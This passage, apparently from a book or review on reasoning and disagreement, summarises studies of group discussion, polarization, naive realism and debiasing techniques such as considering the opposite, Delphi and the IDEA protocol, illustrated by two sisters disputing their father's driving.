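A second experiment, with 174 people, tested how strictly people judge their own arguments as they write them. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem before they had to justify it. If they had checked their reasons as they wrote, they should have dropped wrong answers more often than right ones. They changed 17 per cent of the wrong answers and 13 per cent of the right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They later saw one of their own arguments presented as someone else's, and those who didn't notice rejected 69 per cent of the bad arguments and 43 per cent of the good ones. The second experiment therefore shows more directly than the first that people began to tell good arguments from bad only when they thought someone else had written them.

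### Discussing whether a news story is true

Few disagreements outside a laboratory have an answer that anyone can prove on the spot. *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) tested whether discussion also helps people judge news stories, where they can offer better or worse reasons but no proof. In the study, 111 college students met online in groups of three.

Each student read two false stories and two true ones. One false story claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer, and one true story reported that a Canadian company was making a version of Nutella with marijuana in it. The students rated from 1 to 6 how likely each story was to be true. They then discussed two of the stories for six minutes each, wrote down their own reasoning about the other two, and rated all four again.

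The researchers reversed the ratings for false stories so that a higher score always meant a more accurate judgement. Accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 on the false stories that people discussed and from 3.88 to 4.08 on those they wrote about, though the second rise could have been chance. The writing condition is useful because it let people think again without a group, but the difference between the two gains was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

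On the true stories, accuracy fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. People might therefore have become more doubtful of everything and no better at telling true from false. Turning the ratings for false stories back round makes this easier to check. The figures below combine the stories people discussed with those they wrote about:

| How true people thought the stories were | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
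| True stories | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| False stories | 3.14 | 2.78 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.37 |

People believed both true and false stories less, but their belief in the false ones fell further, so the gap between the two, which measures discernment, grew. Carbone and colleagues tested average accuracy across all the stories, which rises by half as much as the gap. A rise of this size would occur by chance about one time in ten, while the general fall in belief would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand (p < 0.001). So the study is good evidence that people became more doubtful but weak evidence that they became more discerning.

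Carbone and colleagues offer a reason to expect discussion to increase doubt. Even a weak argument can make someone question a story, but showing that a story is true takes facts, and three students on a video call have few of those. More doubt helps when most of the stories discussed are false, but it would do harm if most were true.

Carbone and colleagues think a general change in how people used the scale is unlikely, because the benefit carried over to a new story. Students who had the discussions first became more accurate about the false story they later considered alone (from 3.72 to 4.17), while those who worked alone first did not (from 4.04 to 4.00). But a habit of doubt would also carry over to a new story. The students who discussed first had started with lower scores, so part of their gain may have been a return to the average.

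After the discussion, 30 of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate about the false story improved, while only 16 of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate got worse. Accurate people therefore influenced others more than inaccurate people did, as the argumentative theory predicts. But general doubt could produce the same pattern, since it would make everyone more accurate about a false story.

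### When stubbornness keeps a good idea alive

In these experiments, groups did well because people with wrong answers gave them up. Some philosophers of science have argued that groups also need people who don't give up their ideas too soon, because a good idea can look bad at first.

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show how this could happen. The simulation can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment B works 50 per cent of the time and treatment A 49.9 per cent, but the doctors don't know this. In each round, every doctor gives the treatment she currently thinks better to 1,000 patients and tells the others how many recovered. The difference is so small that if one doctor tried each treatment on 1,000 patients, the worse treatment would come out ahead nearly half the time.

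Without any bias, the doctors accept all of one another's results and always end up agreeing. They sometimes agree on the wrong treatment, because a run of bad luck with B can persuade everyone to stop using it. After that, nobody collects the results that would show their mistake.

Gabriel and O'Connor then add a bias. Each doctor always accepts her own results, but may ignore someone else's if they surprise her. If she thinks that a result had a probability λ of occurring, she accepts it with probability:

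λ^*t*

Here *t* is the strength of the bias. At *t* = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56 per cent of the time at *t* = 0.25 and 32 per cent at *t* = 0.5.

As *t* rose from 0 to 0.75, groups agreed on the better treatment more often. Doctors who favoured B took longer to abandon it, so the group kept collecting results about both treatments. But the groups took longer to agree, and that delay could outweigh the benefit if patients need a decision soon. When the difference between the treatments is larger, most groups find the better one anyway, so the bias helps very little.

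The benefit also depends on doctors staying at least somewhat open to one another's results. In an earlier version of the simulation, doctors rejected *every* result that seemed too unlikely. Some groups then split permanently, with one part using A and ignoring all the evidence for B. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether any of this applies to real groups.

### When people exchange arguments instead of results

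In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) simulate something more like a debate, in which the members of a group discuss a question with two possible answers. Each member starts with some degree of belief in the right answer, and on average they lean slightly or strongly towards it. One member at a time presents an argument for the side she favours, and the others revise their beliefs.

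The simulated members give too much weight to arguments for their own side and too little to arguments against it, and the distortion grows with how sure they are. Suppose that Anna is 80 per cent sure her father is a safe driver. Ruth mentions something that is twice as likely to be true if he is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, Anna should become less sure:

0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 67 per cent

With a medium bias (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Anna would treat the argument as only two-thirds as strong, and end up 75 per cent sure:

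0.8 / (0.8 + 1.33 × 0.2) = 75 per cent

If she had started at 92 per cent, the same bias would make her count Ruth's argument as slight support for her own view. It is an open question whether people distort others' arguments this much. Mercier and Sperber think that myside bias mainly affects how people find arguments, while Baccini and colleagues cite many experiments in which people rated arguments against their views as weaker.

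The researchers ran each version of the discussion 30,000 times. Before discussion, a majority favoured the right answer in about 84 per cent of groups. When members judged arguments without bias, discussion lowered this to 65 per cent in groups of 11 and 52 per cent in groups of 501. Discussion never made a correct majority more likely when all members of a group were equally biased.

Bias reduced the damage in small groups, but Baccini and colleagues say it did so "for the wrong reasons". Biased members changed their minds less, so fewer groups lost a correct majority. These groups would have done better still by voting without a discussion.

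These results look very different from those of the experiments with logic puzzles, mainly because the simulation assumes that people who are wrong can find arguments just as strong as those of people who are right. On the Wason task, there is no good argument for choosing the 4. In the simulation, discussion adds no information about which side is correct, and a few strong arguments early on can lead a group to the wrong answer. The simulated listeners also don't allow for each speaker presenting only one side, just as Anna didn't when her neighbour told her only the good stories about her father's driving.

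The same point helps to explain why stubbornness did more good among Gabriel and O'Connor's doctors than among Baccini's debaters. Continuing to consider a rival idea is most useful when someone is also testing it. The doctors kept treating patients while they disagreed, and the results slowly came to favour the better treatment. The debaters had no such evidence, so disagreeing for longer only produced more arguments from both sides.

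Baccini and colleagues also found that the effect of bias depends crucially on how it is distributed between the two sides. Presumably a group gains if the people who are right are more stubborn than the people who are wrong. But nobody can use this to decide how stubborn to be, because everyone in a disagreement thinks they are right.

### Dividing the work of finding reasons

The philosophers Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel (2018) defend attachment to one's own view on different grounds. They argue that people who disagree can divide the work of inquiry. Anna wants to show that her father is safe, so she will look hard for evidence that he is, and Ruth will look just as hard for evidence that he isn't. Together they will probably find more evidence than two people who had already compromised would. Each will also look for mistakes in the other's case. If both then consider everything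 they have found, their beliefs should fit the evidence better than before.

Hallsson and Kappel conclude that someone can have good reason to stay confident when others disagree with her. If Anna moved halfway to Ruth's opinion at the start of the phone call, she would have less motive to look for the evidence that only she is likely to find.

*Arrogance, Polarisation and Arguing to Win* discusses this argument and Neil Levy's (2019) related argument that overconfidence encourages people in a minority to speak up. The paper objects that we shouldn't expect steadfastness or overconfidence to make people evaluate information better, and that both are likely to harm a group's deliberation.

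The objection is strongest against people who never give way. Dividing the work improves the sisters' beliefs only if each eventually responds to what the other has found. If Anna spends a week collecting evidence and then dismisses everything Ruth has collected, they will have more evidence about their father but still hold the same two opinions. Anna could instead argue for her side as well as she can during the call and decide what she believes afterwards. Wanting to be right may give her the motive to search that this requires, but she doesn't need to be sure that she is already right.

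## Discussion of political and moral disputes

Even if Anna and Ruth came to agree that the chance of an accident this year is 6 per cent, they could still disagree about whether their father should drive. Anna might think his independence is worth that risk, while Ruth might reply that he has no right to impose it on the people he could hit. Each can fully understand the other's argument and reject it without making a logical mistake.

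This removes the check that worked well on the puzzle about Linda. Someone who rejects the proof in that puzzle has to point to a faulty step, and there isn't one. But Anna can reject Ruth's argument without finding a faulty step, by saying that Ruth gives so much weight to strangers' safety because she works on a trauma ward. People can reject most political arguments in this way, because the arguments depend on values and on facts that the listener can't check.

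Agreement also becomes harder to interpret, because people often choose their friends partly for their opinions. If Anna's friends care a great deal about old people's independence, they would probably have agreed with her whether or not she was right.

### Like-minded groups

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied what happens when people discuss politics only with their own side. They brought together 63 Colorado citizens in groups from either mostly liberal Boulder or mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

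Psychologists call this *group polarization*, the shift of a group, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. There are two standard explanations. One is that the group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose five of Anna's neighbours each know two arguments for letting her father drive and one against. The ten arguments in favour are all different, but everyone has the same argument against. If each argument changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a neighbour who had no opinion before considering them would start the discussion at:

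1.5² / 1.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 60 per cent

After the neighbours have shared everything they know, each would be at:

1.5¹⁰ / 1.5 ≈ 38, or a probability of about 97 per cent

Nobody has reasoned badly about the arguments they heard, but those arguments came from five people who already leaned the same way. Five of Ruth's colleagues could reach 97 per cent for the opposite view through the same process.

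The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. A woman who thinks of herself as firmly liberal may find that she is only average in a room full of Boulder liberals, and move further left to remain firmly liberal by comparison. People who have doubts may also keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a second article on the Colorado experiment, reports that even participants' anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. So they were not just saying what their groups wanted to hear. This doesn't show which explanation is right, since someone who changes her position to fit in may come to believe what she says.

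Sunstein (2009), a legal scholar, adds that when groups live apart, their members can discredit what outsiders know and think, so nothing interrupts the process. Anna's suspicion of Ruth could have this effect. If Anna's neighbours share it, they can hear Ruth's accident figures and still give them no weight.

### America in One Room

Other researchers have found that discussion can bring opponents closer together. The political scientist James Fishkin runs *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues in small mixed groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the questionnaire again. Before the discussion, participants receive briefing papers with the arguments for and against each proposal, checked by an advisory committee whose members hold differing views. Moderators are trained not to hint at their own opinions. The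 groups never vote or try to agree, and people give their final answers in private.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the America in One Room poll. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but did not join the discussions.

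The questionnaire had 47 policy proposals, which people rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most sharply. These are some of the average ratings before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
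| Continue to protect people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal on infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. One of the 19 was on a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink reliably but both parties ended up in favour. The gap widened slightly on the Green New Deal.

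Often one party changed its views much more than the other. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 per cent, while Democrats became more opposed to the idea. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports that many of these Republicans had worried about crime and thought that immigrants did not pay taxes. In the discussions they learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. On spending, mainly Democrats changed their views. Their support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent after they considered the cost.

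Most participants did not think the organisers had slanted the discussion, though someone who disliked the shift on immigration might suspect it. More than 90 per cent of participants, and of Republicans and Democrats separately, strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. In the hostile media experiment, by contrast, each side thought the coverage was biased against it.

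People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. This was almost inevitable, because someone at either end of the scale can only stay there or move toward the middle. The most extreme members of the control group faced the same limit, but they moved significantly less than the deliberators on every proposal.

The control group is less useful for ruling out self-selection. The people in Dallas had agreed to give up a weekend to talk about politics with strangers, while the controls only had to fill in questionnaires, so those who went may have been unusually open to persuasion. Fishkin and colleagues also mention that some of the changes had faded by later surveys, although the deliberators' voting intentions still differed from the controls' more than a year afterwards.

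### Two meanings of polarization

The Dallas and Colorado results are not quite opposites, because "polarization" can mean two things. The parties in Dallas depolarized in the sense that the gap between them shrank. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define group polarization as a move in the group's average towards whichever end of the scale is nearer. A mixed group can polarize in this second sense while the gap between its parties shrinks.

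For example, take a room with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whose ratings match the averages in Dallas. On protecting people brought to the country as children, the room's average would go from:

(8.74 + 4.64) / 2 = 6.69 to (9.25 + 6.11) / 2 = 7.68

The group leaned in favour and then moved further in favour, which is group polarization, even though the parties came closer together. But on sending undocumented immigrants home, the same group would start slightly in favour, at 5.6, and end against, at 3.9. Sunstein (2000) had already observed that the groups in Fishkin's polls do not polarize systematically, and he attributed this to the materials they received.

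### What could explain the different outcomes

The Dallas groups had mixed membership, moderators, balanced information and a whole weekend, and they did not have to reach a decision. Any of these could have prevented the shift that occurred in Colorado, and we can't tell which did by comparing the two studies.

Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which people who received only the information, without discussion, changed their opinions little or not at all. So briefing papers alone don't seem to be enough. They may still be necessary, because people who know only one side's arguments have little to discuss.

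In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä randomly assigned people to discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups. Both kinds of group had trained moderators and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another. This suggests that a group can avoid polarizing without including people who disagree, at least if someone makes sure that it considers both sides. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the moderators from that of the rules they enforced.

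Mixed membership may matter more for how people feel about their opponents. In Dallas, people rated how warmly they felt toward each party from 0 to 100. Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. These are large gains, although 35 is still a low rating.

### When the opponent is not in the room

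Governments usually decide how to treat a rival country in meetings that the rival doesn't attend. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, asked whether groups in this position are less biased than individuals. They studied three tendencies that can make people favour confrontation:

- Reactive devaluation of an opponent's proposals.
- *Intentionality bias*, or assuming that an opponent did harm on purpose.
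- Taking larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

In three large experiments, groups were about as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader who made the decision did not differ significantly from groups that decided jointly, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones.

When the members of a group share a bias, neither averaging their judgements nor discussing them is likely to remove it. Suppose that each of five ministers would rate a peace plan at 70 out of 100 if an ally had proposed it, but takes off 15 points because the enemy did. Their average is also 15 points too low. Discussion could correct this if one of them pointed it out, but none will see a reason to object to a judgement they all share. Diversity helps only if it brings in someone who doesn't distrust the enemy, and ministers of different ages, sexes and professions may all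 distrust the same country.

Anna's family could make this mistake too. If Anna discusses Ruth's suggestion of a professional driving assessment with her husband and two neighbours, they may all dismiss it because it came from Ruth.

### Exaggerating the distance between the sides

People also misjudge how far apart their views are. Participants in Gehlbach's school experiment overestimated how much unspecified strangers would agree with them. When people know that someone belongs to the opposing side, they tend to underestimate it.

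Robinson and colleagues studied this with a notorious case from 1986. A young black man, Michael Griffith, died when a car hit him as he ran from a group of white pursuers in Howard Beach, a neighbourhood of New York. The researchers gave 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students at Stanford a summary of the case, and asked how true they thought various statements about it were. The students also estimated how the liberals and conservatives in the study would answer on average. On the scale below, 0 is the most hostile to the victim and 100 the most hostile to his pursuers:

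| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Liberals' estimates | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Conservatives' estimates | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Neutral students' estimates | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

All three groups thought the gap was at least four times as large as it was. They were most wrong about the conservatives, and the conservatives themselves were nearly as wrong as everyone else. All three groups expected the average conservative to be more hostile to the victim than any of the 20 conservatives actually was. Taking a side can't be the cause of the mistake, since the neutral students exaggerated the most. People seem to believe that, on both sides, political views affect everything their holders think.

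Liberal and conservative students both tended to see themselves as less influenced by ideology than other people, including those on their own side, though this can't have been true of all of them. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the influence of ideology on their own answers at 4.2, on other liberals' at 5.1 and on conservatives' at 5.5. Conservatives gave themselves 3.7, other conservatives 5.4 and liberals 5.7.

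The students' estimates may have been better than they look. Robinson and colleagues accept that people may report their own views as more moderate than they are, in which case the true gap would have been wider than 8.9 points. The samples were also small and came from one mostly liberal campus. However, *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) found the same exaggeration in over thirty years of national surveys. It was greater among people who identified strongly with a party or held extreme views.

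Some disagreements are as wide as people think. In another study, Robinson and colleagues asked students who were strongly for or against abortion rights what would happen if the courts restricted abortion. Of those against, 57 per cent thought that most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents, compared with 12 per cent of those in favour. Neither side overestimated this gap, but they did overestimate how much they differed in sympathy for women who had chosen an abortion, partly because the students against abortion rights felt more sympathy than either side expected.

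If Anna makes this mistake about Ruth, she may argue against an opinion Ruth doesn't hold. She might spend the whole phone call explaining why their father shouldn't lose his licence tomorrow, when Ruth would settle for him giving up driving at night.

### Belief in one's own side's objectivity

Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020), in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, measured how Americans explained one another's political choices in the six weeks before the vote. Supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton rated how much the average supporter of each candidate had been influenced by three good reasons, such as careful consideration and knowledge of the facts, and four bad ones, such as propaganda and self-interest.

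People thought that their own side relied more on good reasons than bad ones, by 1.24 points on a seven-point scale, and that the other side relied more on bad reasons, by 3.00 points. Trump and Clinton supporters were much alike in this. Undecided voters thought that both sides relied more on bad reasons, by 1.93 points for Trump supporters and 1.52 for Clinton supporters. The undecided voters may have been wrong too, but they had less reason to favour either side.

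The study compared people's views of their own side and the other side, so it does not show what they thought of themselves. It followed the same people from just before the first televised debate between the candidates until 24 days later, after the final debate. On the influences included in both the first and last surveys, the gap between the two sides fell only from 5.13 points to 4.79.

The debates between Clinton and Trump gave voters several hours of the other side's case, but people saw them very differently. After the first debate, 93 per cent of Clinton supporters thought she had won, compared with 62 per cent of undecided voters and 33 per cent of Trump supporters. People who began with a stronger belief in their own side's objectivity were more likely to think their candidate had won and less likely to change their minds. Those well above average on this belief had about a 1 per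 cent chance of switching sides or becoming undecided by the final survey, compared with 15 per cent for those well below average.

This could just mean that keen supporters are both more confident and harder to persuade. But Schwalbe and colleagues allowed for how strongly people supported their candidate at the start and how much they disliked the other side's personal qualities, and the belief still predicted who would become more partisan. The researchers didn't change the belief experimentally, so the study can't show that the belief made people more partisan.

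### Who is willing to learn

Two people who disagree may each want to understand the other without realising that the wish is mutual. *Underestimating Counterparts' Learning Goals Impairs Conflictual Conversations* (Collins, Dorison and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,614 adults. Participants consistently thought that someone who disagreed with them was less willing to learn about opposing views than they were themselves. Those who thought so most strongly also had a lower opinion of their opponents and expected worse conversations.

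The result doesn't show how willing people really were. Like Pronin's pairs of students, they may have been too generous to themselves or too hard on each other. Ross could not recall anyone who had come to his dialogues hoping to be corrected, so some of the willingness people report may fade once they start arguing. But the participants may have meant only that they wanted to learn what an opponent thinks, which is easier than wanting to find out that she is right.

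Outside researchers later accused one member of the team, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #2*, a public page about this paper, lists where the data for each study came from.

People misread their opponents' feelings as well. In four studies with 1,707 people, Dorison and Minson, in *You can't handle the truth!*, found that people in a dispute overestimated how threatened the other person felt, and that this made them more confident that they could persuade that person. Naive realism statistically accounted for the effect. If Anna is sure that her view is just what the facts show, she may assume that Ruth has gone silent because she feels threatened, when Ruth may only be bored.

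### Whether discussion changes these beliefs

Most of this research measured what opponents believe about each other without having them talk to each other. Fishkin and colleagues describe a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland that provides the clearest evidence that discussion can change these beliefs. Afterwards, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more "open to reason". Seeing opponents as more open to reason is close to the reverse of naive realism's third tenet.

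The Dallas poll measured how warmly people felt towards each other, not whether they thought each other biased. Anna has always felt warmly towards Ruth and still thinks her biased. But if dislike makes people see bias, as Walker and colleagues' experiments suggest, the warmer feelings in Dallas may also have made people less likely to think each other biased. The people with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. However, there were only ten of them, and people who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise.

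Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings to the conditions under which people met. They draw on research into prejudice suggesting that contact between hostile groups works best when the groups have equal status, a common goal, a reason to cooperate and institutional support. In Dallas, each small group had to agree on questions for the experts, so Republicans and Democrats could finish a task together without agreeing about immigration. An unplanned argument meets few of these conditions and can easily turn into the spiral of suspicion and hostility that Kennedy and Pronin described.

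Telling people about their opponents can also help. Collins and colleagues gave some people a short message that made them think their opponents were more willing to learn about the other side's views. In both American party politics and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, these people then thought better of their opponents and were more willing to talk to them in future. Collins and colleagues didn't test whether the message also led people to give more weight to what their opponents said in conversation.

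## Procedures tried in groups

Researchers have tried many small interventions in disagreements, such as the message Collins and colleagues gave people about their opponents' willingness to learn. Some are meant to make people less sure that they are the more reasonable party. Others are meant to produce a better forecast or settlement without changing that belief. For example, Anna and Ruth could average their figures for their father's risk and get a sensible answer while each still thought the other biased.

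### Arguing against oneself

Asking people to be fair achieves little if they think they already are. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) got people to think about the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that brought it to mind. People judged new evidence on a social issue in one experiment and tested their impressions of someone's personality in the other. Thinking about the opposite possibility reduced bias more than being asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

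Ruth could try this when Anna describes last Tuesday's drive. Ruth thinks one good drive proves very little, so she could ask herself whether she would say the same about one bad drive.

Considering the opposite does not always have much effect. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested it as a remedy for *anchoring*, the influence of a number people have seen beforehand. The technique lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs (d = 0.33, a borderline result) but did not clearly change ratings of its service.

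The technique may also make people more moderate whether or not they were wrong. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People may split the difference between their own answer and the opposite one, or become less certain and move toward the middle. Moving from 2 per cent to 6 after thinking about Ruth's 10 would bring Anna closer to the truth if the real risk is 5 per cent, but further from it if the real risk is 2. Under either explanation, the technique is most useful for questions where people tend to be too extreme.

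Babcock and colleagues used a similar idea with the 49 pairs of business students who bargained over the motorcyclist's claim. In 23 pairs, the students first read that people in lawsuits often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling. They then listed the weaknesses in their own cases. The other 26 pairs did neither.

| | Listed weaknesses | Did not |
|---|---|---|
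| Pairs that settled | 96 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Average legal fees per pair | $13,478 | $27,308 |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses at the award | $4,676 | $21,783 |

The researchers conclude that the bias disappeared when students listed the weaknesses in their own case. A gap of $4,676 could be due to chance, but with only 23 pairs it is also compatible with a true gap of about $17,000. The difference in settlement rates comes from nine failures to settle in one group and one in the other. This difference may also overstate the effect, as an earlier experiment with the same court case seems to have done, judging by Hippel and Hoeppner's repetition of it.

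The list probably mattered more than the warning that came with it, though nobody tested the list without the warning. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

The students also had no tactical reason to be dishonest, because their opponents never saw the lists. Anna might not tell Ruth that she has only ridden with their father in daylight, but she could write it down for herself.

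### Learning about naive realism

Simply warning people about bias mostly fails, but explaining it more fully may work better. *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a description of naive realism that did not mention the conflict or a neutral text. Hawkish participants who read about naive realism reported more openness to the other side's account of the conflict than those who read the neutral text. The description did not have this effect on dovish participants.

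Surprisingly, the lesson worked on the people who seemed least likely to accept it. In *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?*, Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin suggest this is because hawkish participants in the third experiment were better than dovish ones at recognizing the bias in themselves after reading about it. Dovish participants may also have had less room to change, since they resisted the other side's account less to begin with.

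The researchers relied on what people said, which is weaker evidence of a change of mind than their behavior would be. Someone who has just read that people wrongly dismiss their opponents' views has an obvious reason to say she is open to them, but she might still give them no weight in an argument the next day.

The effects of training about bias can also fade. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review of training research, describes a study by Aczel and colleagues that tested people again after four weeks. Those who had learned the definitions of biases and ways to avoid them showed no lasting improvement. Those who had practised spotting similarities between situations in which biases occur did slightly better on a combined score for four statistical errors, but not on any single bias.

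### Judging oneself and another person together

*Bias in bias recognition* reports an attempt to close the gap between how people see themselves and how they see others. In the experiment, 1,009 people predicted how someone's existing opinions would affect a judgement. In one scenario, Steve dislikes his colleague Sarah and Bob likes her. Sarah gives $50 to a colleague whose house has burned down, and participants predicted how generous each man would think she had been.

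Some people made predictions for Steve and Bob. Others imagined themselves in Steve's place and made predictions for themselves and Bob. The researchers scored each prediction from −4 to 4, with a higher score for more influence from existing opinions. The averages over eight scenarios were:

| | Steve's role | Bob's role |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for Steve and Bob | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Predictions for oneself and Bob | 1.11 | 1.14 |

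People who imagined themselves in Steve's place expected almost the same bias from themselves and Bob. They seem to have thought better of Bob, not worse of themselves, since they still expected to be less biased than other people expected Steve to be. No group made predictions only for themselves, so the experiment can't rule out that people's views of themselves changed too.

Pronin's students had also rated themselves and other people in the same questionnaire, yet they still claimed to be less biased. So making both ratings together isn't enough. It may help if people predict what a particular person would think in a particular situation, without asking how biased anyone is. If Anna did this for herself and Ruth, she might be less inclined to suspect Ruth of bias, though she probably wouldn't suspect herself any more than before.

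### Imagining the other side's view, or asking about it

Mediators often tell people to put themselves in the other person's place. In 2006 Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman found that this can backfire when people are competing. People who considered the other members of their group were less self-serving when judging what share would be fair, but then took more for themselves because thinking about the others had led them to expect selfishness.

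People may also imagine the other person's view wrongly. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which people predicted such things as a stranger's emotions or a spouse's preferences. Telling people to take the other person's perspective did not consistently make them more accurate. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they could talk to the other person about the subject first. Ruth could therefore learn more about why Anna wants their father to keep driving by asking her than by trying to imagine her reasons.

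Imagining the other side's reasons may still help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans who discussed a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text in groups of three. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing alone or watching an unrelated video. Those who talked to the chatbot answered questions about what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Those who wrote alone answered similar questions.

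The researchers scored the discussions on how well people justified their views, responded to counterarguments and looked for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62 per cent of the video groups. The benefit came from groups with members on both sides of the issue.

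People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of their reasoning, but Eyal's experiments give reason to be cautious about such reports. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so people might have picked up a style from the chatbot that the model then scored highly. Li and colleagues checked the scoring against another model and, for 108 messages, against human judgements, and found it reliable. But the scores measure how people discussed the policy, not whether they reached better conclusions.

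### Estimating in private before and after discussion

Other procedures change how people exchange opinions. The best known is the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer a question privately. A coordinator then shows them everyone's answers without names, often with reasons, and they answer again. Because the answers are anonymous, people can change their minds without backing down in public, and they can't dismiss an answer because of who gave it. The method wouldn't work for two sisters, since each would know which answer was the other's, but it could work for a larger family.

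Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi with other methods in a 2001 review. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of people's first answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in two and equal in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two.

The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate", "aggregate") adds a conversation. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used it with 25 people, mostly psychologists, in groups of five. The participants judged 25 published findings in social and behavioural science that other researchers had already tried to repeat.

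For each finding, people spent about 15 minutes reading and then privately wrote down the lowest, highest and most likely chance that it had held up. They then saw one another's estimates and reasons, with names removed, and discussed them face to face for about 15 minutes. A moderator who did not know the answers encouraged them to consider a range of opinions. Each person then made a second private estimate, and the researchers averaged the second estimates. The average fell on the correct side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the findings.

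After discussion, 20 of the 25 people were more accurate overall. Of their 625 estimates, 254 moved towards the right answer by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 moved away from it by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same. The average improvement was therefore:

(254 × 13 − 121 × 11) / 625 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

The right answer was always 100 or 0 per cent, so nobody could overshoot it, and the groups' averages must also have improved by about three points. People therefore did not get this improvement just by moving closer to one another, as the sisters did when their average stayed at 6 per cent.

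The study doesn't show that discussion caused this, because it had no comparison group of people who reconsidered alone. People could also have learned from the written estimates and reasons before anyone spoke. The evidence for Delphi is stronger in this respect, since researchers have compared it with other methods.

### AI mediators

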